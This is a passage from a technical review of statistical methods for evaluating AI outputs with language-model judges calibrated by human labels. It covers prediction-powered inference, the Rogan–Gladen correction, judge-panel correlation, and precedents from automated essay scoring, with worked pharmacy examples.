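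*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to people and language-model judges who compare two answers, A and B. Each human rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person reports A, B or a tie when each is the right verdict. Each judge has a single number for how strongly it favors whichever answer comes first. This number is estimated by showing the judge every pair in both orders. If its odds of preferring A are 9 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 1 when A comes second, its odds without the effect of position are the geometric mean, 3 to 1, and coming first multiplies an answer's odds by three. The statistical model updates these estimates as new comparisons arrive and returns a probability for A, B and a tie.

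Raters must be able to call a tie. If they have to pick one answer, an even split could mean that half of them prefer each answer or that they all find the answers equally good, and collecting more ratings of this kind won't show which is true.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, BayesJudge distinguished a judge with a strong position bias from an unbiased one. Leaving out the position term reduced the model's predictive log-likelihood about twenty times as much as leaving out the human error rates. But the simulated bias was large, and Soumik found almost no position bias in recent judges. BayesJudge has no term for markdown, length or self-preference, which now seem to matter more.

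Zhang and colleagues also tried the model on the news summaries that Narayanan studied, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. They hid one person's verdicts at a time and predicted them from the other people, from the judge (GPT-4o-mini), or from both:

| Evidence | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
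| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the judge made the model much better at predicting experts and much worse at predicting crowdworkers. The crowdworkers outnumber the experts, so without the judge the model mostly reflects the crowdworkers' opinion. The judge agrees more with the experts, so adding it moves the result toward their opinion. This is probably an improvement if the evaluator cares about expert opinion, but the evaluator has to decide that before fitting the model, because the model can't determine it. A larger judge would not remove the need for this decision. Narayanan found that making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap with the crowdworkers, and the three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

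A reliability model can also show that a judge is hardly worth including. *The RAT* (2026) uses a Bayesian model to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering. Its judges recognized most good results but also accepted many bad ones. Adding large numbers of their verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples helped less than even a modest amount of further human labelling.

### Why several judges are worth less than their number

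An evaluator might hope to replace the human score with a panel of judges. If k judges each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

so the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7. A bias that all the judges share doesn't shrink at all.

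With the judge variance of 0.25 used above, those five judges have a combined error variance of 0.17. A sixth judge would reduce it only to 0.167. One human score would reduce it to 0.145, even with a variance of 1, four times that of a single judge, because the person's mistakes differ from the judges'.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found this kind of shared pattern when three judges and three people scored model-written legal reasoning. The judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to the models rather than human judgement. The judges still ranked the three experimental settings in the same order as the people, so their shared error affected individual scores more than the overall comparison.

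Human errors can be correlated with the judge's too, especially if reviewers see its verdict first. If c is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight for the human score is

w = (σ_J² − c) / (σ_H² + σ_J² − 2c)

In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 makes c equal to 0.25 and the human weight zero, so the evaluator would have paid for a human score that adds nothing to the judge's. Blind review therefore matters for combining scores as well as for checking the judge.

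### Vetoes and discrepancy rules

An average lets strengths offset a fault, even when the fault is serious enough that the output should fail. Suppose the pharmacist gives an answer 0 out of 10 because it recommends a dangerous dose, and the judge gives it 9 for clarity and tone. With the inverse-variance weights, the combined score is 7.2. A veto prevents this by failing the output whenever a reviewer finds an error of a type on a fixed list, whatever its other scores.

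Giving more reviewers a veto catches more fatal errors but rejects more good outputs. If a person and a judge each miss 20% of fatal errors and wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are independent, letting either one veto an output means that 4% of fatal errors are missed and almost 10% of good outputs are rejected. If the person and the judge tend to miss the same errors, adding the second veto catches fewer additional errors.

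Taking the lower of two scores is a milder version of a veto. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) notes that a widely used set of student essays combines two raters' scores differently for different essay questions, sometimes adding them and sometimes taking the lower or the higher. Taking the lower or higher score introduces its own bias. With the error variances used above and no judge bias, the lower of the human and judge scores averages 0.45 points below the true score. An evaluator might accept that bias in a safety check, but not in an estimate of average quality.

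Under a discrepancy rule, the human score stands unless it differs from the judge's by more than a set amount, in which case the output gets another reading. *The Computer as a Silent Partner* argues for this rule in essay scoring because a large gap between the human and machine scores suggests that the human score is far from the true one. In the running example, with an unbiased judge, the expected human error is 80% of the gap, because human error accounts for 80% of the combined error variance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 7% of outputs have a gap of more than two points.

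A one-point judge bias would raise that share to 19%. More outputs would need a second reading, but the judge's bias would not enter the scores directly, as it would in an average. The weakness of the rule is that it can't catch an error that the person and the judge share, since there is no gap to trigger another reading. (Where a wrong verdict does serious harm, the further reading needs stricter rules of its own.)

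### The precedent of essay scoring

Testing companies have combined human and machine scores for more than twenty years. ETS, which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions, built the essay-scoring program e-rater. Unlike a language-model judge, e-rater scores measurable features such as grammar, vocabulary and organization, using weights learned from human-graded essays.

Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, describe an unusually good test of the alternatives. It used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, served as the standard, and the researchers tried to predict it from the other sitting in four ways:

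| Scoring method | Human readings per essay | Within half a point of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 | 72.9% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | about 1.15 | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 2 | 76.6% |
| One human combined with e-rater | 1 | 77.7% |

Combining one human score with e-rater's worked slightly better than using two human scores and took half the human effort. The check rule, which called for a second human in about 15% of cases, did almost as well. But the standard came from different essays by the same writers, so a program could do well on this test by recognizing good writers. An evaluator who needs to know whether one particular answer is correct can't assume the same benefit.

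ETS at first chose the check rule for the GRE. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. The human score stood if e-rater roughly agreed with it. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, with a further reading if those differed by more than a point. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater to imitate training on weaker writers. The need for further human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the final writing score improved, presumably because more essays got a second human reading.

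The English-language test TOEFL took a middle course. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL*, recommended letting e-rater contribute to the score only when it was within 1.5 points of the human score on one type of essay and 1.0 on the other. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, later argued for combining human and machine scores on the GRE as well. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine now scores TOEFL writing and speaking responses, and ETS uses human ratings to train the engine and monitor its accuracy.

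Adding a newer machine score to an average does not always improve it. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared equal-weight averages of human, e-rater and GPT-4 scores with a second human's score. On the GRE, averages that included a human score matched the second human about as well as the first human did, or better. On Praxis, a test for teachers, the human raters agreed very closely, and adding GPT-4 slightly lowered the correlation. The formula for fixed weights shows how this can happen. If the errors are independent and there is no bias, an equal average of a human score and a machine score is less accurate than the human score alone when the machine's error variance is more than three times the human's.

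Texas uses the human score instead of averaging it with the machine score. An automated engine scores every written answer on the state's English-language school tests and sends at least a quarter to people, whose score becomes final, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). People score all the Spanish-language answers. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that people scored 28.2% of the 9.69 million responses in that spring's reading and writing tests. About 10% of all responses went to people at random, and most of the others that people scored went to them because the engine had low confidence in its score. The human readers did not see the engine's scores.

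Texas also uses vetoes and discrepancy rules. An essay automatically gets a zero if it has fewer than nine words or mostly copies the reading passage. An essay that scores zero for ideas also gets zero for language conventions. When two human readers differ by more than a point on either part of an essay, an expert's score is doubled and replaces the sum of theirs.

Because the final results mix human and engine scores, any engine bias remains in the scores of responses that people never read, as in the 0.735 example. Texas limits this bias by requiring the engine's average score on each question to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and every question met the agency's criteria on the random sample. That tolerance is small for one student's essay but large for a statewide average, where almost all the random error cancels out.

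## Correcting an average judge score with human labels

An evaluator who has a random sample of human labels can remove a judge's average bias instead of tolerating it as Texas does.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's judge passes or fails N = 2,000 answers in a quiet month, and the pharmacist blindly reviews a random n = 200 of them. In the long run she would pass 60% of the assistant's answers, so θ = 0.6. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The evaluator wants to estimate θ and doesn't know the judge's sensitivity or specificity either.

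### Why the raw pass rate is biased

For this judge, the equation introduced earlier for the expected pass rate p gives

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

The judge's average exceeds θ by the false passes minus the false fails, here 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel only when θ is 0.75. The usual 95% confidence interval from 2,000 verdicts is narrow, from 0.64 to 0.68, but misses the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity and found that the raw interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ.

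When raw judge scores are tested for significance, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist can be highest when the judge agrees almost perfectly with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found this in simulations for many measures of agreement on numeric scores. Presumably, when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error looks statistically significant.

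### Rogan–Gladen: solving for the true rate

The oldest correction solves the equation above for θ. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set. Suppose the pharmacist's 200 labels come out like this:

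| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist passes | 106 | 12 | 118 |
| Pharmacist fails | 22 | 60 | 82 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Sensitivity is then 106/118 = 0.898 and specificity is 60/82 = 0.732. If the judge passes 66% of the other 1,800 answers, the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.732 − 1)/(0.898 + 0.732 − 1) = 0.622.

The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it magnifies every sampling error in the numerator. The variance is approximately

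[p(1 − p)/(N − n) + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. With the true rates, and 80 bad and 120 good answers, the standard error is 0.048. The pharmacist's 200 labels alone have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035. The correction removes the bias, but here the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge altogether.

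### PPI: subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the judge's average error, as in the earlier example of a judge that scored 0.15 too high:

PPI estimate = p̂_rest − (p̂_cal − Ȳ)

Here p̂_rest is the judge's pass rate on the N − n outputs that nobody reviewed, p̂_cal is its pass rate on the calibration set, and Ȳ is the human pass rate on that same set. In the example this gives 0.66 − (0.64 − 0.59) = 0.61. The formula works equally well for graded scores. Statisticians have long known it as the difference estimate (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*).

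PPI is precise when the judge's errors vary less than the labels themselves:

variance = Var(Ŷ)/(N − n) + Var(Ŷ − Y)/n

The judge is wrong on 18% of answers, so its error has a variance of 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176, compared with 0.24 for the human labels. The standard error is 0.032, slightly lower than with human labels alone.

A weak judge makes PPI less precise than the human labels alone. The judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested had a J of 0.17 and disagreed with people on 41% of answers. With 200 human labels and 1,800 further verdicts from that judge, PPI would have a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.035 for the labels alone.

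### PPI++: choosing the judge's weight

Rearranging the PPI formula shows how to fix this weakness:

PPI estimate = Ȳ + (p̂_rest − p̂_cal)

The evaluator starts from the human average and adjusts it for the luck of the draw. The judge passed 66% of the unreviewed answers but only 64% of the pharmacist's sample, which suggests that her sample was slightly worse than usual and that her average of 0.59 is a little low. PPI adds the full two points. But the judge is often wrong, so some of the gap is only noise in its verdicts. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the adjustment by a weight λ:

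PPI++ estimate = Ȳ + λ(p̂_rest − p̂_cal)

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge and reports the human average. With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI. Because the sample is random, the expected gap between the judge's two pass rates is zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight changes only the variance:

variance = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, Ŷ)/n + λ² Var(Ŷ) × [1/n + 1/(N − n)]

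This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = (1 − n/N) × Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ)

For pass/fail verdicts the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J = 0.144, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. The best weight is therefore 0.9 × 0.144/0.224, or about 0.58. (Some software compares the calibration set with all N outputs and drops the factor 1 − n/N. The estimate is the same.) At this weight the variance becomes

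Var(Y)/n × [1 − (1 − n/N)ρ²]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. Here ρ² is 0.385 and the standard error is 0.028. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take 200/(1 − 0.9 × 0.385), or about 306 labels. This is the effective sample size.

Rogan–Gladen belongs to the same family, because its formula reduces exactly to the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J when the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set. The table compares the methods. The weights, standard errors and effective sample sizes in it come from the true rates, and the estimates come from the pharmacist's sample.

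| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.590 | 0.035 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 0.602 | 0.028 | 306 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.610 | 0.032 | 238 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.622 | 0.048 | 106 |

A parabola is symmetric, so any weight above 2λ*, here 1.16, gives a less precise estimate than using no judge. PPI's weight of 1 is below that limit, and Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J is above it. For pass/fail verdicts, the best weight is at most 1 and 1/J is at least 1, so Rogan–Gladen cannot be more precise than PPI when the calibration set is a random sample.

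PPI++ also works well with a poor judge. For the weak judge above, the best λ is about 0.15, and the 200 labels give the same precision as 205 would without the judge, so the judge adds almost nothing but does no harm. Rogan–Gladen would have a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to be useful for a pass rate.

The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, so PPI++ is guaranteed to do at least as well as human labels alone only when the sample is large. When labels are scarce, Arawjo's software, evalstats, pulls the estimated λ toward a more stable value, and it reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The pharmacy judge's ρ² is just under 0.4, but the judge still adds the equivalent of 106 labels, so the 0.4 threshold seems a little strict for estimating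 a single average.

### An older method with weaker metrics

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used essentially the same correction before language-model judges were common. They based it on control variates, a technique that reduces the noise in an estimate by subtracting a correlated quantity whose average is known. Their automatic scores came from metrics such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer. They proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance.

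The savings were small, only 7% to 13% of the cost of human evaluation. Chaganty and colleagues explain why with a formula for the factor by which a metric reduces the number of human judgements needed:

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the metric's correlation with the average of many human ratings, and γ is the variance due to rater noise divided by the variance of real differences between outputs. For one question-answering system, ρ was only 0.31. On most of the rating tasks, γ was near 1, where even a perfect metric would only halve the number of ratings needed. Rater noise therefore limits how many ratings can be saved, however good the judge is. When raters edited summaries to fix them instead of scoring overall quality, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36, but each summary cost about $0.40 to edit, compared with $0.15 to score.

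### Learning what each score is worth

PPI++ multiplies every judge score by the same number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive an estimator that drops this restriction and has the lowest variance that large samples allow. It replaces each judge score with μ(Ŷ), the average human label among outputs that received that score:

estimate = average of μ(Ŷ) over all N outputs + average of Y − μ(Ŷ) over the n reviewed outputs

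The evaluator learns μ from the calibration set. In the pharmacist's sample, 106 of the 128 answers the judge passed were good, so μ is 0.828 for a pass. Of the 72 it failed, 12 were good, so μ is 0.167 for a fail. The judge passed 65.8% of all 2,000 answers, so the estimated share of good answers is 0.658 × 0.828 + 0.342 × 0.167 = 0.602. The second part of the formula is zero here because the two values of μ are the sample averages for passes and fails.

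This is also the PPI++ estimate. A pass/fail verdict has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so a single weight captures all the information the verdict gives about the human label. Chen and colleagues show that the two methods are equally precise in large samples.

Graded scores are different, because the steps between them may be unequal. In one of their simulations, outputs belong to three equally common groups that the judge scores 1, 2 and 3. The groups' average true quality is 1, 2 and a value ranging from 3 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. When the third average is 9, true quality rises by one point between scores 1 and 2 but by seven between 2 and 3. With 200 labels and 2,000 outputs, the variance formulas then give standard errors of 0.26 for human labels alone, 0.21 for PPI, 0.14 for PPI++ and 0.11 for the efficient estimator.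 The methods ranked in the same order in the simulation. All the corrections kept roughly the right error rate, and those that learned a flexible μ gave the narrowest intervals.

This flexibility requires enough labels at every score. If only three of the pharmacist's 200 answers received a 1, the average of their labels would be mostly noise, and it would be better to fit a smooth curve or merge neighbouring scores. Hofer and colleagues developed a related Bayesian method that estimates how often people accept the outputs that receive each judge response, then weights those rates by how common each response is. The method improved substantially on plain PPI for judges that give a few discrete, poorly calibrated responses.

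The Rogan–Gladen correction also extends to graded scores if the evaluator estimates a full confusion matrix. In a simulation of 1,000 paper reviews with six possible verdicts, Lee and colleagues modelled a judge that avoided extreme verdicts. It gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250. The correction brought the estimate down to about 265, but the corrected estimate had a standard error five times that of the uncorrected one.

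### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs, with true pass rates from 0.1 to 0.9, judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. They measured each method's coverage, which is how often its 90% confidence interval contained the true pass rate.

Intervals from raw scores usually had far too little coverage, while coverage for the corrected methods was generally close to 90%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels, because it divides by an estimate of J that can be close to zero.

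The same group then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and a competitor, and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept the human votes for 10% of the comparisons and hid the rest. Both judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

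| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| PPI++, efficient estimator | close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

Coverage of the raw scores fell to 0% in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. It was nearly perfect when GPT-5.2 compared Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because that judge's errors happened to cancel out. An evaluator looking at raw scores could not tell whether the errors had cancelled. A Rogan–Gladen interval 0.9 wide always contained the true value because it excluded very few possible values.

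The comparison leaves out an important baseline, an estimate from the human votes alone. A tenth of each dataset is 41 to 49 votes, and the standard formula for that many votes gives 90% intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The PPI++ intervals were no narrower. The test shows that PPI++ can safely correct a bad judge, but it provides no evidence that these judges reduced the number of human votes needed.

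### Ranking metrics and a production test

Search systems need an extra step because people label individual results while the evaluator wants a score for each query. A common score is Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts PPI++ to this case. A direct application would consider every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant documents in the whole collection, which may contain millions of documents. *PRECISE* considers only the K results that affect the score, so a top-four list has 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

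The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method uses these probabilities to calculate an expected score for the query. For Precision@K, this is the average of the K probabilities. Listing the possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant results would matter for scores that are not averages. PPI++ then treats each query as one output, with a human score Y for a few queries and the judge's expected score Ŷ for all of them.

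*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports tests on a public set of shopping searches. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries, which cost $946, cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would give. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku cut it to 3.86 for $79, and 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well as 60,000. After a certain point, the small number of human labels limits the precision, and adding more judge scores doesn't help.

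Divekar also describes a test on a live search system. The team ranked the existing version and two new ones using 8,400 judge scores and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. An experiment with real customers confirmed the ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by 4.07%. Raw judge scores had failed to separate the three versions. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

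Divekar blames the failure of the raw scores on an upward bias that was similar for every version, but a bias of exactly the same size would cancel out in comparisons between versions. The scores more likely failed because an inaccurate judge shrinks real differences, as the pass-rate equation predicts.

### The case for Rogan–Gladen

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite knowing that it can have a higher variance than PPI. Their reason is that the calibration set often isn't a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. A team may collect human labels once, perhaps choosing extra bad answers to study the judge's mistakes, and then reuse those labels for months.

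Suppose that half of the pharmacist's 200 answers were good and half were bad, while 60% of the assistant's answers are good. The judge, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would pass 60% of her sample and 66% of the rest. The average results would be:

- PPI: 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56
- PPI++: 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.06, or about 0.53
- Rogan–Gladen: 0.50 + 0.06/0.6 = 0.60

In this case, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is correct. The six-point gap in the judge's pass rates is a real ten-point difference multiplied by J, so dividing by J recovers the real difference. If the sample were random, the same gap would be due to chance, and dividing by J would exaggerate it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a PPI++ estimate must use a weight of 1/J to stay unbiased when the calibration labels come from a different system.

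The choice of method therefore depends on what the evaluator believes has stayed the same. PPI and PPI++ need the sample to match the outputs under evaluation. Rogan–Gladen allows the share of good answers to change but needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay fixed, which they may not. In the Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4o-mini had an estimated specificity of 0.74 when Claude faced Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when Claude faced Qwen3, although each estimate rests on only a few dozen labels.

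Rogan–Gladen is much more attractive if the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates. With sensitivity and specificity known exactly, the 2,000 verdicts in the pharmacy example would give a standard error of about 0.018 without any new human labels. Most of the method's uncertainty comes from estimating those rates from a small sample. Lee and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by labelling a small pilot set and then choosing how many good and bad answers to include in the rest of the sample. For the pharmacy judge, their rule gives about 106 good and 94 bad answers, which would lower the standard error only from 0.048 to 0.047.

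Their own results also show that, even with unlimited judge verdicts, Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of model comparisons.

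Their Chatbot Arena intervals were far narrower than those Chen and colleagues found with the same method. With GPT-4.1-mini judging six older models, the 95% intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. More labels and less evenly matched models probably explain much of the difference. The published summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach, with suitable caution, as "often, though not always, more reliable" for the same number of labels.

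### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Maximum likelihood is another way to use the judge's error rates. It estimates θ, sensitivity and specificity as the values that make all the observed counts most probable, including counts of verdicts that have no human label. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++, but with few labels it can give implausible estimates of the error rates.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* limits the search to a plausible range. By default, this range is a 75% credible interval for each error rate, calculated from the calibration set. In the pharmacist's sample, the judge passed 106 of 118 good answers, so the search would cover only sensitivities between about 0.86 and 0.92. More labels make the range narrower.

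The bounds introduce a little bias but lower the variance. On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of potentially unsafe model responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and more than 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

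If a bound is wrong and stays fixed, it causes a bias that more data does not remove, so an unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, misestimating how often the judge flags good outputs does the most damage. The bounds also come from the same labels as the likelihood, and the paper's theory does not cover this reuse. The method looks most useful when a team has a few dozen labels and can tolerate a small bias.

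### What the corrections assume

PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator rely on people reviewing a random sample of the outputs. Suppose the pharmacist reviewed only answers that the judge had failed. About 18% of them would be good, so she would find false fails but no false passes. The judge would look too strict, and PPI would raise its pass rate from 0.66 to 0.84, further from the true 0.60. The evaluator can review some kinds of output more often, but only if the inclusion probabilities are known and the formula weights the outputs accordingly.

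The corrections also need blind review. If the pharmacist saw the judge's verdict and adopted it in half of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, her pass rate would rise to 0.63. The judge's measured bias would fall from six points to three, and the PPI estimate would be 0.63, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the judge's influence on her labels.

Finally, the reviewed outputs must come from the same population as the rest. Divekar warns that even a gradual change in what customers search for can weaken the correction. A new judge prompt changes the judge's errors, but the evaluator can rerun the judge on the old calibration set and keep the human labels. A new version of the assistant is harder to handle because the pharmacist has not labelled any of its answers, and the judge may make different mistakes on them.

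## Testing a judge and reusing human labels across models

Correcting an average takes new human labels for each system, so many teams prefer the shortcut that Kim describes. They test the judge against people once and, if it meets a threshold such as 80% agreement or a correlation of 0.6, report only its scores.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human scores behind such a test are often a poor standard for comparison. Their example is SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries that Narayanan also studied. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries at once and scored each from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested judges on fluency. One used a three-point scale, another tried a scale up to 100, and the third sometimes had the judge choose between two summaries. One prompt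 never defined fluency, and another contrasted it with "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A correlation between the judge's and raters' scores is hard to interpret if their tasks differed this much.

Some teams check only whether the judge repeats its verdicts, which is a much weaker test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score every time for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people. The people agreed almost perfectly with each other, so noisy labels don't explain the low correlations. The models are old and weak, but a better judge can repeat a systematic error just as consistently.

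### What an agreement rate guarantees

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is mainly about how many human labels a judge can save, but it also shows how much bias a given agreement rate allows. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of outputs, it is wrong on the other 1 − r. If all those errors go the same way, the bias is 1 − r, either upward or downward.

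If r = 0.85, about what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4, the bias can be as large as 15 points. Suppose assistant A is right 70% of the time and the judge wrongly fails 15% of A's answers, while assistant B is right 45% of the time and the judge wrongly passes 15% of B's answers. The judge's scores are then 55% for A and 60% for B. It agrees with people on 85% of each assistant's answers, yet it ranks the worse assistant first.

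Without further assumptions, a ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only when their true gap is larger than 2(1 − r), here 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a point or two. To guarantee the correct ranking of models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

This is a worst case. The judge in *LongDS-Bench* agreed with reviewers on 93% of the audited answers, so its bias could have been as large as seven points, but its 22 false passes and 9 false fails partly cancelled, leaving a bias of only three points. A bias also leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for every system. But an evaluator can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a judge's errors cancel or whether its bias is the same for every system.

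Rankings are most likely to be wrong when the judge is weaker than the systems it grades. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each assistant's answers with its own, 84 of which are right. Assistant A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and assistant B gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. The judge marks A wrong on those 4 questions and right on the 12 that A and the judge both got wrong, so A scores 96. B is the better assistant but scores only 90, because the judge marks it wrong on 10 questions it got right. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every system is right on every question the judge gets right. In a more realistic test, they had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, grade the ten best models on that exam, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

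Agreement also changes with the system under evaluation, even when the judge's error rates stay the same:

agreement = sensitivity × θ + specificity × (1 − θ)

The pharmacy judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It would agree with people on 76% of answers from an assistant that is right 30% of the time, 82% for one that is right 60% of the time, and 88% for one that is right 90% of the time. With an 80% agreement threshold, the judge would fail for the first assistant and pass for the other two. Youden's J is 0.6 for all three, so it summarizes the judge better than the agreement rate does.

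### The alternative annotator test

A fixed threshold also ignores how much people disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead test whether the judge would be as good a choice as another human annotator. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 outputs. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, output by output, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. This gives two shares: a_J, how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and a_H, how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if a significance test supports

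a_J > a_H − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats the comparison with each person set aside in turn and adjusts for having run several tests. The winning rate ω is the share of people the judge beats, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose three pharmacists label 100 answers, and the evaluator compares the first pharmacist with the judge by how well each matches the other two. They match equally well on 75 answers, the pharmacist does better on 15, and the judge does better on 10. Then a_J is 0.85 and a_H is 0.90, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.05. With the allowance for experts, the judge exceeds the threshold by three standard errors and passes. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it exceeds the threshold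 by only one and fails. An evaluator should therefore report the allowance, ε, along with the result. A larger allowance for experts makes economic sense because they cost more, but it makes the test easiest to pass on tasks where expertise matters most.

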